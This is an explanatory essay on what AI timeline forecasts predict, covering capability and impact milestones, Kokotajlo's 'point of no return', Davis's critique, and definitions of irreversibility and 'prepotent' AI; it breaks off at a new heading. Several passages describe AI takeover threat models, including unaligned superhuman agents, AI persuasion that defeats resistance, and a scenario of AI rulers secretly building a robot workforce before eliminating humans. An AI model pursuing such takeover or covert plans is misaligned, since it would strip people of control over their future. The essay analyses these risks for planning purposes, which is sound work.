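# What AI Timelines Predict: The Point of No Return or the Point When Nobody Relies on the Past

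## What an AI timeline predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. People who work on AI often quote timelines and use them to choose careers, to decide whether a five-year project is worth starting, and to argue about how fast governments need to move. One forum user objected that timelines are of little use unless the speaker specifies the milestone, and that "AGI" or "transformative AI" is too vague. The objection seems right, because nobody can check a predicted date without knowing which event it is for. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, remarked that sophisticated people in the field love to ask which milestone a timeline refers to, and that the usual answers all concern what AI can do.

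Two other answers define the predicted event by people's situation. The first is that a timeline predicts the point of no return, after which some stated group, such as humanity or the people trying to make AI safe, can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was giving odds on this as early as 2020. The second is that a timeline predicts when the world will have changed so plainly that no significant observer, meaning no one whose judgement counts, still uses the past as a guide to the future. This event has no settled name, so this report calls it the "recognition point". People disagree about who counts as a significant observer. A forecaster who says "ten years" might mean either of these events or a different one.

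### Reading a forecast as a distribution

Nobody has the evidence to pick out one year with confidence, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many of them. Suppose someone gives these (invented) chances for some milestone:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
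| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50%, spread thinly | |

The forecaster's single most likely year for the milestone, the mode, is 2028. The median is 2031, because the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year. The two dates differ because the distribution is lopsided: the milestone can't arrive in the past, but it could be delayed by decades. The forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2028 at one in five, so it would be a mistake to treat 2028 as the expected date. The average date isn't a useful alternative, since any chance that the milestone never arrives makes the average infinite, while the median is still 2031.

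The philosopher Toby Ord describes a real forecast with this shape in an essay arguing that people should hold wide distributions over arrival dates (Ord (2026), *Broad Timelines*). The forecast, one of Kokotajlo's, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its middle 80 percent runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policy maker who understood the whole forecast would sum it up as "no idea when", and that this would mislead people less than "four years".

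Journalists have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. When its members later updated their forecasts, several newspapers reported that they were backing away from their earlier views. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that the newspapers had compared its old mode with a newer figure based on medians, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

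The same post contains a second mix-up, between two events that a timeline might predict. It lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI going back to 2018, but the entry for November 2020 is based on a statement, quoted in the post, that gave even odds of the *point of no return* coming by 2030. The group that wrote the post defines its milestones in footnotes and publishes its numbers, and the same mix-up is probably more common among people who do neither.

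### Capability milestones and impact milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. It is a capability milestone, defined by what a system can do, so a system can reach it even if nobody outside the company that built it has ever used it. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which makes it an impact milestone. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* (2023), an encyclopedia entry on a site for safety researchers, makes the same distinction between capability and impact.

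Definitions based on capability vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects several. The definition in OpenAI's charter is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A stricter standard, which forecasters abbreviate to TED-AI, requires a system to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach scores systems on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 percent.

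Even one term can refer to two different thresholds. In one well-known survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, while in another it meant machines that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use the term in both senses, in different chapters.

AI also doesn't gain all its abilities at once. In 2026 it disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The result impressed Ord, but he still said to expect at least one blatant error from current models in every hour of conversation (Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). There may be no single year in which AI overtakes people at proving theorems, repairing machinery in the field and designing chip-making equipment all together. If so, "the year of AGI" depends heavily on which ability the forecaster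 is waiting for.

Ord thinks AGI is a useful idea with a blurred edge, and compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud and rope themselves together before they enter it, but once the mist thickens around them they will argue about whether they are inside. Ord thinks AI has reached the mist. This seems a fair defence of using the term to plan from a distance, but the blurred edge makes it harder to settle a forecast now.

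The term "transformative AI" came into use partly to avoid comparisons with human minds. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that "AGI" and related terms direct attention to systems that are human-like or very general, though AI might radically change society without being either. The standard definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A system that sped up science enormously could qualify while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

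Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgement and added a longer version, under which any one of three things is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
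- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI, advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

A system might satisfy the first item decades before anyone could know it, because people would have to decide afterwards what had driven the transition. The second item is a test of capability, which AI could pass before any employer had changed anything. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither item strictly implies the other.

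In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, but at 30 percent it doubles in under three. The assumption about use matters as much as the number. If such software existed but governments forbade most uses of it, so that growth stayed at 3 percent, Cotra's milestone would have arrived, but Karnofsky's shorter definition would remain unmet because no transition would have taken place. One person's forecast of "transformative AI" may therefore be about when the software will exist, and another's about when the transition will happen.

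Some critics think the comparison with past revolutions is too vague to support any forecast. By one estimate, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, the classic years of the Industrial Revolution, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Software contributed a lot to the later growth, so one could argue that transformative software already exists. I don't think anyone using the term means that, and Open Philanthropy published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, larger than most talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" implies.

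Tying the definition to growth settles some of this but creates a different problem. In an economy growing at 1 percent a year, AI could take over most decisions from humans over 150 years without growth ever reaching the threshold.

### Existence, use and social change

Two forecasters can expect the same future and still give different AI timelines. Suppose that in December 2026, Ines and Tom both expect a company to build a system in 2029 that can do any job a person can do from a computer, and to keep it in-house. They expect the system to go on sale in 2031 and to do most of the office work in rich countries by 2035. They also expect that in 2041 the last economist either of them respects will give up extrapolating from twentieth-century trends. Ines says that AI is three years away because she is dating the building of the system. Tom says fifteen because he is dating the end of that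 extrapolation. Tom may well think Ines reckless, and Ines may think Tom complacent, but they would find nothing to bet on because they give the same odds on every event. Evidence couldn't settle their disagreement, but they could resolve it by each saying which event they are dating.

Sarma and colleagues note that even after agreeing on definitions, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. But much of the apparent dispute resembles the one between Ines and Tom. To sort it out, the RAND group separates three stages that a milestone might mark.

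The earliest is existence, when a system with the capability runs somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Outsiders may not know, and even the developer may struggle to verify a broad capability in controlled tests. Use comes next, when people have built the capability into widely used products and ways of working but its larger effects have not yet appeared. Social change begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast existence and economists tend to forecast social change, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

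The length of the gaps is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades after the first adoption to rise. Sarma and colleagues counter that software spreads almost instantly through the cloud, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. These facts are largely compatible because they concern different steps. ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly people will try a product, which is the step from existence to use, while the factory delay mostly concerns the step from use to social change, since owners had bought the motors before productivity rose. Fast adoption of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the later step will also be fast.

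Ord gives a reason to expect some delay even with an extremely intelligent system. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple, because that takes relationships, trust and a memory of how the company has behaved in bad years. Some of that experience comes only with calendar time, and running more copies of the system doesn't speed up a business cycle. Ord puts the extra lag at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The range is a guess, and it is at least as wide as the gap between many people's "short" and "long" timelines.

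Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion by giving each event its own date. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil started by asking in what year AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and in what year humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as now. The first question is about when such AI will exist, while the second is about a time when society has already changed a great deal.

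But the answer to a precise question can depend on details that have little to do with why anyone asked it. Ord points out that the answer to the first question may depend on the last 1 percent of remote jobs, some of which people might keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Ord wanted the forecast in order to know the deadline for influencing AI, and working that out from the remote-jobs date takes a second forecast.

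## The point of no return as the end of useful influence

Six years earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) had proposed in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people forecast this deadline directly. He defined the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. He thought that day might come years before the events that forecasters usually try to date, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI.

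### Why a planner would want this date

Kokotajlo starts with how people use timelines to plan their careers. Someone who expects powerful AI soon will avoid plans that take many years to produce results, because by then it may be too late. People who reason this way tend to picture an AI takeover in which AI systems have firm political control of the world, give humans orders and hold a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo objects that a plan could become useless well before that. Work on reducing the risk helps only while the people doing it can still affect the result, and they might lose that ability while humans still appear to be in charge. Planners therefore need to know when they will lose it.

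Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 and hopes to spend the ten years after it on safety research. Suppose also that AI will take political control in 2040, but the last realistic chance to prevent this will pass in 2034. If the student plans around the takeover date, the doctorate seems to leave eight years for useful research. Only two of those years come before the point of no return, so a job that starts now looks much better.

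The last chance to prevent an AI takeover can't come after the takeover, but the size of the gap between them needs evidence. If the gap were usually an hour, the distinction wouldn't affect anyone's career. Kokotajlo's case for a gap of years rests on three scenarios, which he offered as possibilities without saying how likely they were.

### Three ways to lose influence early

In one scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and is keeping it isolated from the world. Nobody knows how to align it, or get it to pursue the aims its developers intend. Other developers will soon have their own versions and will release them, because there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned agent would be strong enough to oppose an unaligned agent. Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to change the outcome at this stage, even if the AI then takes years to conquer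 the world.

The scenario requires several conditions to hold at once. If somebody knew how to align the system, the first developer could release a safe one and use it for defence. If the imitators were five years behind, that would leave five years for research or diplomacy. If they could be persuaded quickly, everyone might agree to wait. Influence ends in this scenario when persuading the imitators would take longer than they need to catch up.

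In Kokotajlo's next scenario, which has no superhuman agent, companies build many weak, specialised AI systems into the economy. These begin to drive a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years instead of days. AI's abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making it safe. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. The risk reducers wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

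This is the most ordinary of the three stories, since industries often become harder to regulate as they get richer. But a rich industry can rarely block regulation completely. Governments eventually restricted smoking despite opposition from a wealthy and well-organised tobacco industry, although it took them decades. So the scenario makes a better case that influence would become more difficult than that it would end, unless something else irreversible happens during the delay.

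The last scenario requires only AI that is very good at persuasion. Kokotajlo imagines that persuasion tools have ruined "collective epistemology", or how a society works out what is true. Politics has become so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take AI risk seriously. They focus instead on the favourite topics of ideological factions, which have better persuasion tools than the risk reducers because they have more money and data. He adds a variant in which the risk reducers fall apart as a community, or get worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans.

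The post gives this variant only one sentence, but it deserves more. One group can reach its point of no return before everyone else reaches theirs. If a community of researchers quarrels and disbands, for example, it has lost its influence, but humanity may have lost very little, because other people can take up the work.

One reader of the post doubted that AI would seek political control, since politics is slow and a superhuman system might build self-replicating machines instead. That probably depends on how quickly AI improves. If it takes months or years to pass through the human range of ability, political control could help it gain resources and security in the meantime. Kokotajlo's argument holds in both cases. If AI skipped politics, the visible takeover would be an even worse date to plan around, because people would have so little warning of it.

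Ord had said much the same about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, Ord mentions climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that people could pass the point of no return before the damage arrives. Ord advises focusing on the "time of action", when people can still do something. The climate comparison helps because the delay is physical. An ice sheet may take centuries to melt after warming has destabilised it, so a government that waited for the sea to rise could act centuries too late.

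Kokotajlo later narrowed the definition in an edit to the post, separating points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. AI timeline forecasts cover only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will *not* have ended useful influence by 2035, and a separate 95 percent chance that no war or pandemic will have done so. The student's AI forecast uses the 60 percent, while the decision about graduate school should use 57 percent (0.60 × 0.95). The restriction is sensible, because a pandemic could otherwise make an AI forecast come true, but it leaves borderline cases, such as a war between two states over chip factories.

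### Writing the definition as a formula

Kokotajlo describes the point of no return in three ways in one short post. It is the day the group can no longer significantly reduce AI risk, the date when it is too late to change the direction things are going, and the date when the group has significantly less influence than it used to. These dates can differ, because a group whose influence fell from large to moderate would have significantly less than before but could still reduce the risk.

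He gave no formula, but one is easy to construct, and it makes the forecaster's choices easier to see. Let *I*(*t*) be the group's remaining influence at time *t*, measured as a difference between two chances:

*I*(*t*) = (chance of a good outcome if the group does its best from *t* onwards) − (chance of a good outcome if the group does nothing from *t* onwards)

If the group could raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 percent by starting today, its influence today is 10 percentage points. The point of no return, *T*, is then:

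*T* = the first date *t* on which *I*(*t*) < *f* × *I*(today)

Here *f* is a fraction the forecaster chooses. If *f* is 0.2, the point arrives when the group's best efforts would change the chance of a good outcome by less than 2 percentage points.

Under this formula, the point of no return can also arrive because things have gone well. If researchers solved the whole problem tomorrow, a good outcome would be nearly certain whatever the group did, so *I*(*t*) would fall almost to zero and the point of no return would have arrived. Kokotajlo's own wording, taken literally, has the same consequence, because nobody can significantly reduce a risk that has almost gone. A 50 percent chance of passing the point by some year is therefore not necessarily a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a forecaster who means only the bad cases should say so.

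**The fraction.** The table gives two invented histories of a group's influence, as a share of what it had in 2026.

| Year | Gradual loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| 2028 | 75% | 98% |
| 2030 | 50% | 95% |
| 2032 | 30% | 90% |
| 2034 | 15% | 5% |
| 2036 | 5% | 2% |

With gradual loss, the first year in the table with influence below one half is 2032, below one fifth is 2034, and below one tenth is 2036, so the choice of fraction alone moves the date by four years. With sudden loss, all three fractions give 2034. Kokotajlo never chose a number. His phrase "significantly less influence" might mean half as much, but in the comments on the post he wrote of the time when the remaining influence "mostly dries up", which sounds more like a tenth.

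In the same discussion he said that "we" could be any group, or even a single person, with some present influence that might shrink drastically. Humanity's point of no return can come before that of a person within it, because the formula compares each group's influence with its own past influence. Suppose humanity as a whole can now change the chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points, and the head of one AI company, acting alone, can change it by 4. Some years later, only that company's decisions matter much, so humanity's figure has dropped to 5 points while the company head's is still 4. If *f* is 0.2, humanity has passed its point of no return but the company head has not.

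**The available interventions.** "The group does its best" is the vaguest part of the formula. A participant in the discussion pointed out that if we count everything people could physically do, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, so the list of interventions should include only actions that the group could realistically think of and carry out.

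People who want the same outcome can disagree about what belongs on the list. One reader of the post argued that companies and academics would both oppose any delay to AI, and that companies could outspend any lobbyist, so only a popular movement could force a delay. Another person replied that popular movements are for overcoming massive organised opposition, and that while there is none and people are still calm, it is better to persuade officials directly than to risk making the subject partisan. The advocate of quiet persuasion therefore has until the opposition organises, while the advocate of a movement may have longer, since a movement is supposed to work against organised opposition.

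### The falling ball

Zack M. Davis criticised the whole concept during a later review of 2020 posts held by LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo published the post. Davis agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo had written about the point of no return as a feature of the world rather than of a planner's map of the world. Davis called this the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating something in one's own reasoning as a property of things outside it.

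Davis's example was a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what we have to stop it with. Suppose we have a net that breaks above some limit. Davis gave the limit in units of force, but the calculation should use momentum, which is mass times speed. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. A net that can absorb 19.6 kg·m/s can stop the ball only during the first two seconds of its fall, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first four.

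If the net is strong enough, there is no point of no return before the ball lands. A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. A net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s could stop the ball at any time in the first five seconds of its fall, so it would work right up to the impact.

Davis thought it would be odd for "ball risk reducers" to decide how strong a net to buy by working out when they will lose the ability to stop the ball. That time depends on the strength of the net. A charity that decides how much to spend on alignment research by asking when the point of no return will come is using the same circular reasoning, because successful research would move the date.

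This is a good objection to talk of a single point of no return, but it doesn't show that such points exist only in people's heads. Once somebody has chosen the net, the two-second limit is as much a fact about the world as the weight of the ball. A buyer can also escape the circle by listing the deadline and price of every net in the shop, then choosing from the list. Planners could do the same with interventions, giving each its own deadline. For example, a campaign for a new law might have to succeed before AI companies become too powerful to regulate, while a new alignment technique might remain useful until somebody releases an unaligned system.

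Davis had a stronger argument about cases more complicated than nets. Influence over something as large as the development of AI depends on so many causes that there is probably no usefully identifiable moment when everything went wrong. If there were one, Davis would find it surprising and think it needed explaining. Planners have a range of causal models of varying detail, each with its own account of what would have happened if people had acted differently. A future historian could date the takeover itself exactly, Davis argued, because it is a physical event, but the historian's date for when it became too late would vary with the model.

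Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism and accepted that the post might have given a misleading impression, but said he hadn't fallen for the fallacy himself. He also pointed out that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we". This answers only part of the complaint, because the net in Davis's example stands for the means of intervention, which the post leaves almost entirely open.

Another participant defended the single date as a toy model, using the film *Armageddon* as an example. The last moment when people could save the Earth by blowing up the asteroid comes some time before impact. The same participant thought planners needed some concept for the stretch between the present and the final disaster, however subjective it was. Davis saw no substantive disagreement but wanted authors to label their toy models. Kokotajlo was willing to add the label if the post went further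 in the review, although he thought most readers already knew that influence belongs to the map. By September 2022 he wanted to replace the concept, and that month he published a short post titled *Replacement for PONR concept* (2022), using his abbreviation for "point of no return".

### Influence that drains away, comes back or has already gone

The original post says that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this might have begun years ago. Davis thought this read like an afterthought, and that the post should have treated gradual loss as the main picture and any single date as a rough approximation. *Operationalizing timelines* (2023), which lists events that a timeline might refer to, raises the same objection that the ability to reduce AI risk may fade instead of ending at a threshold.

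The two histories in the table show why the speed of the decline matters. If influence collapses within a year or two, nearly any fraction gives the same date, and forecasters can argue about the date without first agreeing on a definition. If influence declines steadily, the date depends mostly on the fraction they picked. Influence seems to collapse in the scenario with imitators close behind and to decline steadily in the one with AI built into the economy. Whether the point of no return is a natural thing to forecast therefore depends partly on which kind of future one expects, and neither Kokotajlo nor Davis had much evidence about that.

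Davis also argued that anyone who is pessimistic about alignment and expects AI soon should think that most of the loss lies in the past. On this view, some of it happened when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the alignment problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another reader suggested that if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer.

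Kokotajlo replied that he had meant his definition to rule this out. It measures loss from the influence people have now, which always counts as 100 percent, so the point of no return can't already have passed. Even if people had far more influence five years ago, the point comes when they lose most of the little they have left. This baseline suits the purpose, because a student choosing a career in 2026 can't use the opportunities Wiener had in 1960.

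It complicates forecasting, however, because "now" keeps moving. In the gradual history, a forecaster who sets *f* at 0.2 in 2026 will name 2034. By 2032 the group has 30 percent of its original influence, and a fifth of that is 6 percent, so a forecaster using the same fraction then will name 2036. The deadline has moved two years later even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

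A steady proportional decline makes this worse. If a group's influence halves every three years and *f* is one eighth, the point of no return is three halvings, or nine years, away. A year later it is still nine years away. By 2050 the group would have lost more than 99 percent of the influence it had in 2026, and its forecasters could still correctly say that the point of no return was nine years away. Fixing the baseline solves this, for example by defining the threshold as "a fifth of the influence this group had on 1 January 2027". Anyone comparing forecasts from different years needs to check that they use the same baseline.

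Influence can also recover. *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025) describes one point of no return as the time when too little political will remains to switch powerful AI off. A commenter asked how political will could have a point of no return when it rises and falls. The author answered that the term applies only when there is no going back, because institutions are so captive that no independent will to govern is left. The formula above needs the same correction. It would count a single bad year, so *T* should be the first date after which influence *stays* below the threshold. This makes the point much harder to recognise, since anyone who says that it has passed is also predicting that influence will stay below the threshold in every later year.

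People disagree even about whether some influence has already been lost. The same author wrote that one large country could once have decided to make a ban on superintelligence its priority, and that this is now close to inconceivable. The commenter thought it was still quite conceivable, because China's leader could order it, or voters in a democracy could elect an anti-AI government after AI had wrecked the job market. They disagreed about what was possible at the time they were writing, and neither had a way to settle it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to act.

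Influence may also rise before it falls. One reader of Kokotajlo's post described two possibilities. In the first, people can steer slightly away from catastrophe today, but less each year, until only a miracle would help. In the second, people are trying to shape something they can't yet see, and each year they know more and can do more. The second possibility complicates the advice Kokotajlo drew from short timelines. If a group's influence will peak in 2032, a five-year training that ends that year could be well timed, even if the point of no return comes in 2034.

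### What is left for a planner

The central claim still holds. People who want to change how AI turns out should plan around the period in which they can do so, and that period may end before anything that looks like a takeover. Davis accepted this much from the start. But no single date works for every group and every kind of action.

Even for a single group, the date leaves out something a planner needs. If *f* is 0.2, the gradual and sudden histories have the same point of no return, 2034. Two hypothetical people, Ines and Tom, have careers that span six two-year periods, the first beginning in 2026 and the last in 2036. Ines starts work at once and does one unit of useful work in every period. Tom trains for the first two periods and then does two and a half units in each of the remaining four. The value of the work in each period is the amount done multiplied by the share of influence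 left at the start of that period.

| | Gradual loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, who starts at once | 2.75 | 3.90 |
| Tom, who trains first | 2.50 | 4.80 |

Ines has the better plan if influence declines gradually, but Tom does if it collapses in 2034, because most of the influence is still there when the training ends. Two forecasters could agree that the point of no return is 2034 and give a student opposite advice, and each could be right given their own forecast. They would find the disagreement only by comparing their whole curves. The calculation is crude because it treats all useful work as having the same deadline, but a planner could repeat it with a separate curve for each intervention.

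Estimating a curve takes more work than naming a year, though perhaps not much more than naming a year responsibly. As *Operationalizing timelines* notes, a forecast of the point of no return has to be built from forecasts of narrower events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that by 2032 some developer will have an unaligned superhuman agent with imitators close behind, and an 80 percent chance that this would end the group's influence. That makes a 24 percent chance of losing influence this way. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 15 percent chance that the economic scenario will have ended the group's influence by then, and a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools will have. If the three were independent, the chance that none of them will have ended the group's influence would be 0.76 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance that the point of no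 return will have passed by 2032.

They surely aren't independent, since rich AI companies would be among the first to use persuasion tools. But a critic who sees the calculation can at least say which number looks wrong. The 30 percent concerns whether developers will have built the systems by 2032, and the 80 percent concerns what people could still have done about them.

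## Different kinds of irreversible change

People can't undo electrification, but they still decide how to generate power, what to charge for it and when to cut it off. So a change can be irreversible without anyone losing control of it. Kokotajlo defined the point of no return by how much influence a group still has. Other writers who call an AI-driven change irreversible may mean that society couldn't bear the consequences of going back, that nobody could stop the machines, that people would lose to an AI that tried to kill them, or that nobody is willing to switch the machines off. These events could be decades apart, and some might be welcome.

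### Going back would cost too much

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone include irreversibility in their definition of "transformative". They count a change as irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it would be impossible or enormously expensive, and it adds, removes or damages something that has no working substitute. Since it is hard to prove that nobody could ever undo a change, they require only that it be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

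Electricity is an irreversible change because societies depend on it. Getting rid of it now would disrupt health care and international trade and very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons also qualify, because they changed the incentives of great powers. Even if governments dismantled every warhead tomorrow, their engineers would still know how to build more, and generals would have to plan for that.

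Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then sort practically irreversible changes by how much of life they affect and how large they are:

| Level | What AI could irreversibly change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
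| Radically transformative | The same, but enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the *radical* level in this table, so transformative AI could arrive by the table's definition before it arrives by Karnofsky's.

A sudden advance in AI might also skip levels, bringing radical change with no smaller change beforehand as a warning. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, transformed warfare but did not lead directly to any broader transformation.

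All three levels describe what a technology has the *potential* to do, since nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. The research group Convergence Analysis borrows much of the definition but drops the word "potential", so that transformative AI is AI that actually "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Under this definition, forecasters must again allow for a delay between when the AI exists and when society changes. Convergence Analysis acknowledges this delay but thinks it may be short.

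"Practically irreversible" changes vary widely in how hard they are to reverse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as one example. Its inventor patented it in 1878, and most people still use it, although many think its layout is poor. Anyone who dislikes it can easily buy a different keyboard, but most people don't think switching is worth the trouble. Giving up electricity, by contrast, would kill people. A forecaster who says that AI will soon be "impossible to reverse" could mean something like either case.

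Irreversible changes can be good or bad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that being locked into a path implies nothing about its quality. Convergence Analysis counts as transformative both an end to poverty through AI-designed energy systems and a man-made virus that kills nearly everyone. AI might even reverse things that people had given up on reversing, such as inequalities left by colonialism, although it could also strengthen them. A mistake does more harm if it can't be undone, which is a reason to think carefully beforehand even about changes that look good.

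### Nobody could stop it

A stricter test is what people could do about the change if they all cooperated. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in a way that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed that they should. Redirecting the change doesn't count as stopping it.

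Electricity fails this test. If everyone on Earth agreed to give it up, engineers could shut down the power stations within days, though the result would be horrific.

Critch and Krueger suggest that any one of several abilities might be enough to make a system prepotent, even if it couldn't outthink people at everything: doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond, or persuading nations to hand over control of their resources. They compare the second ability to that of a virus, which can destroy a much larger organism by getting past its immune system, without being smarter than the organism in any way.

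They also put three events in order:

*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(misaligned)

*T*(transformative) is when people deploy an AI technology whose effects are as large as those of the earlier revolutions. Humanity might still be able to stop or reverse these effects. After *T*(prepotent), humanity can't stop or reverse them but may still be able to steer them. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned" only for prepotent AI that would make the world unsurvivable for humans, so after *T*(misaligned) people can no longer prevent their own extinction.

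The order follows from the definitions, because every misaligned system in this sense is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative. The order doesn't determine how much time separates the three events. All three could happen on the same afternoon, or the first could happen without the others ever following. "Deployment" here includes changes to a system that people are already using. A system could also cross the last threshold without changing, if a war destroyed the resources or coordination that people needed to survive its effects.

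This ordering conflicts with how Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative." They define the word to include irreversibility, while Critch and Krueger allow that people might reverse a transformative change. So a reader who hears only that "transformative AI" has arrived can't tell whether anything irreversible has happened.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would be a disaster by default, though not necessarily. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for people, as most planets are. The argument's weak point is that developers select for AI systems that do what people want, rather than picking at random, and they might select well enough to avoid disaster. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated effort would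 lower the risk, but don't estimate how much would remain. They ask why anyone would take that risk when AI that people can still stop might also bring great benefits.

### People would lose to a hostile AI

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, uses "point of no return" in a different sense. *My AI Opinions*, his list of forecasts from June 2026, defines it as the point at which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

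An AI could reach this point in two ways. It might be able to eliminate everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government or the economy that people could no longer coordinate to stop it from eventually gaining that ability. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion is the easiest route, since an AI that can talk people out of resisting needs less power of other kinds.

A footnote adds that the AI must be able to survive, which means having a plan for generating power and running data centres once the humans are gone. This condition makes the first route take much longer. An AI that could kill everyone in 2035 but would stop when the power stations failed would not have reached the point of no return by that route. The condition makes sense if the worry is an AI that aims to secure its own future, but it leaves out one that acts without regard to its own survival.

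One story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how far apart in time two kinds of irreversible change can be. Two AI systems declare themselves the new government and win a global war with the help of humans who side with them. The survivors live pleasantly under their rule, and many fall in love with AI companions meant to placate them. Meanwhile, the rulers secretly build a robot workforce that can run an economy without people. They start using the living world, including humans, as raw material only after that workforce is ready. People lose any realistic chance of changing course when they lose the war, but the AI systems still need humans until the robots are ready, which might take decades.

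Alexander's test and Critch and Krueger's can give opposite answers about the same system, because Critch and Krueger suppose that all humans agree and leave the AI as it is, while Alexander supposes that the AI is hostile and leaves humans as divided as they are. A very powerful AI that always shuts down when its operators tell it to isn't prepotent, because people could stop it. But if it were hostile, it could eliminate them, so they have passed Alexander's point of no return.

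Passing that point could therefore still lead to a good future, and Alexander estimates only a one in five chance that the first AI to pass it would want to eliminate humanity. After that point, people would depend on the AI's motives.

### People could switch it off but won't

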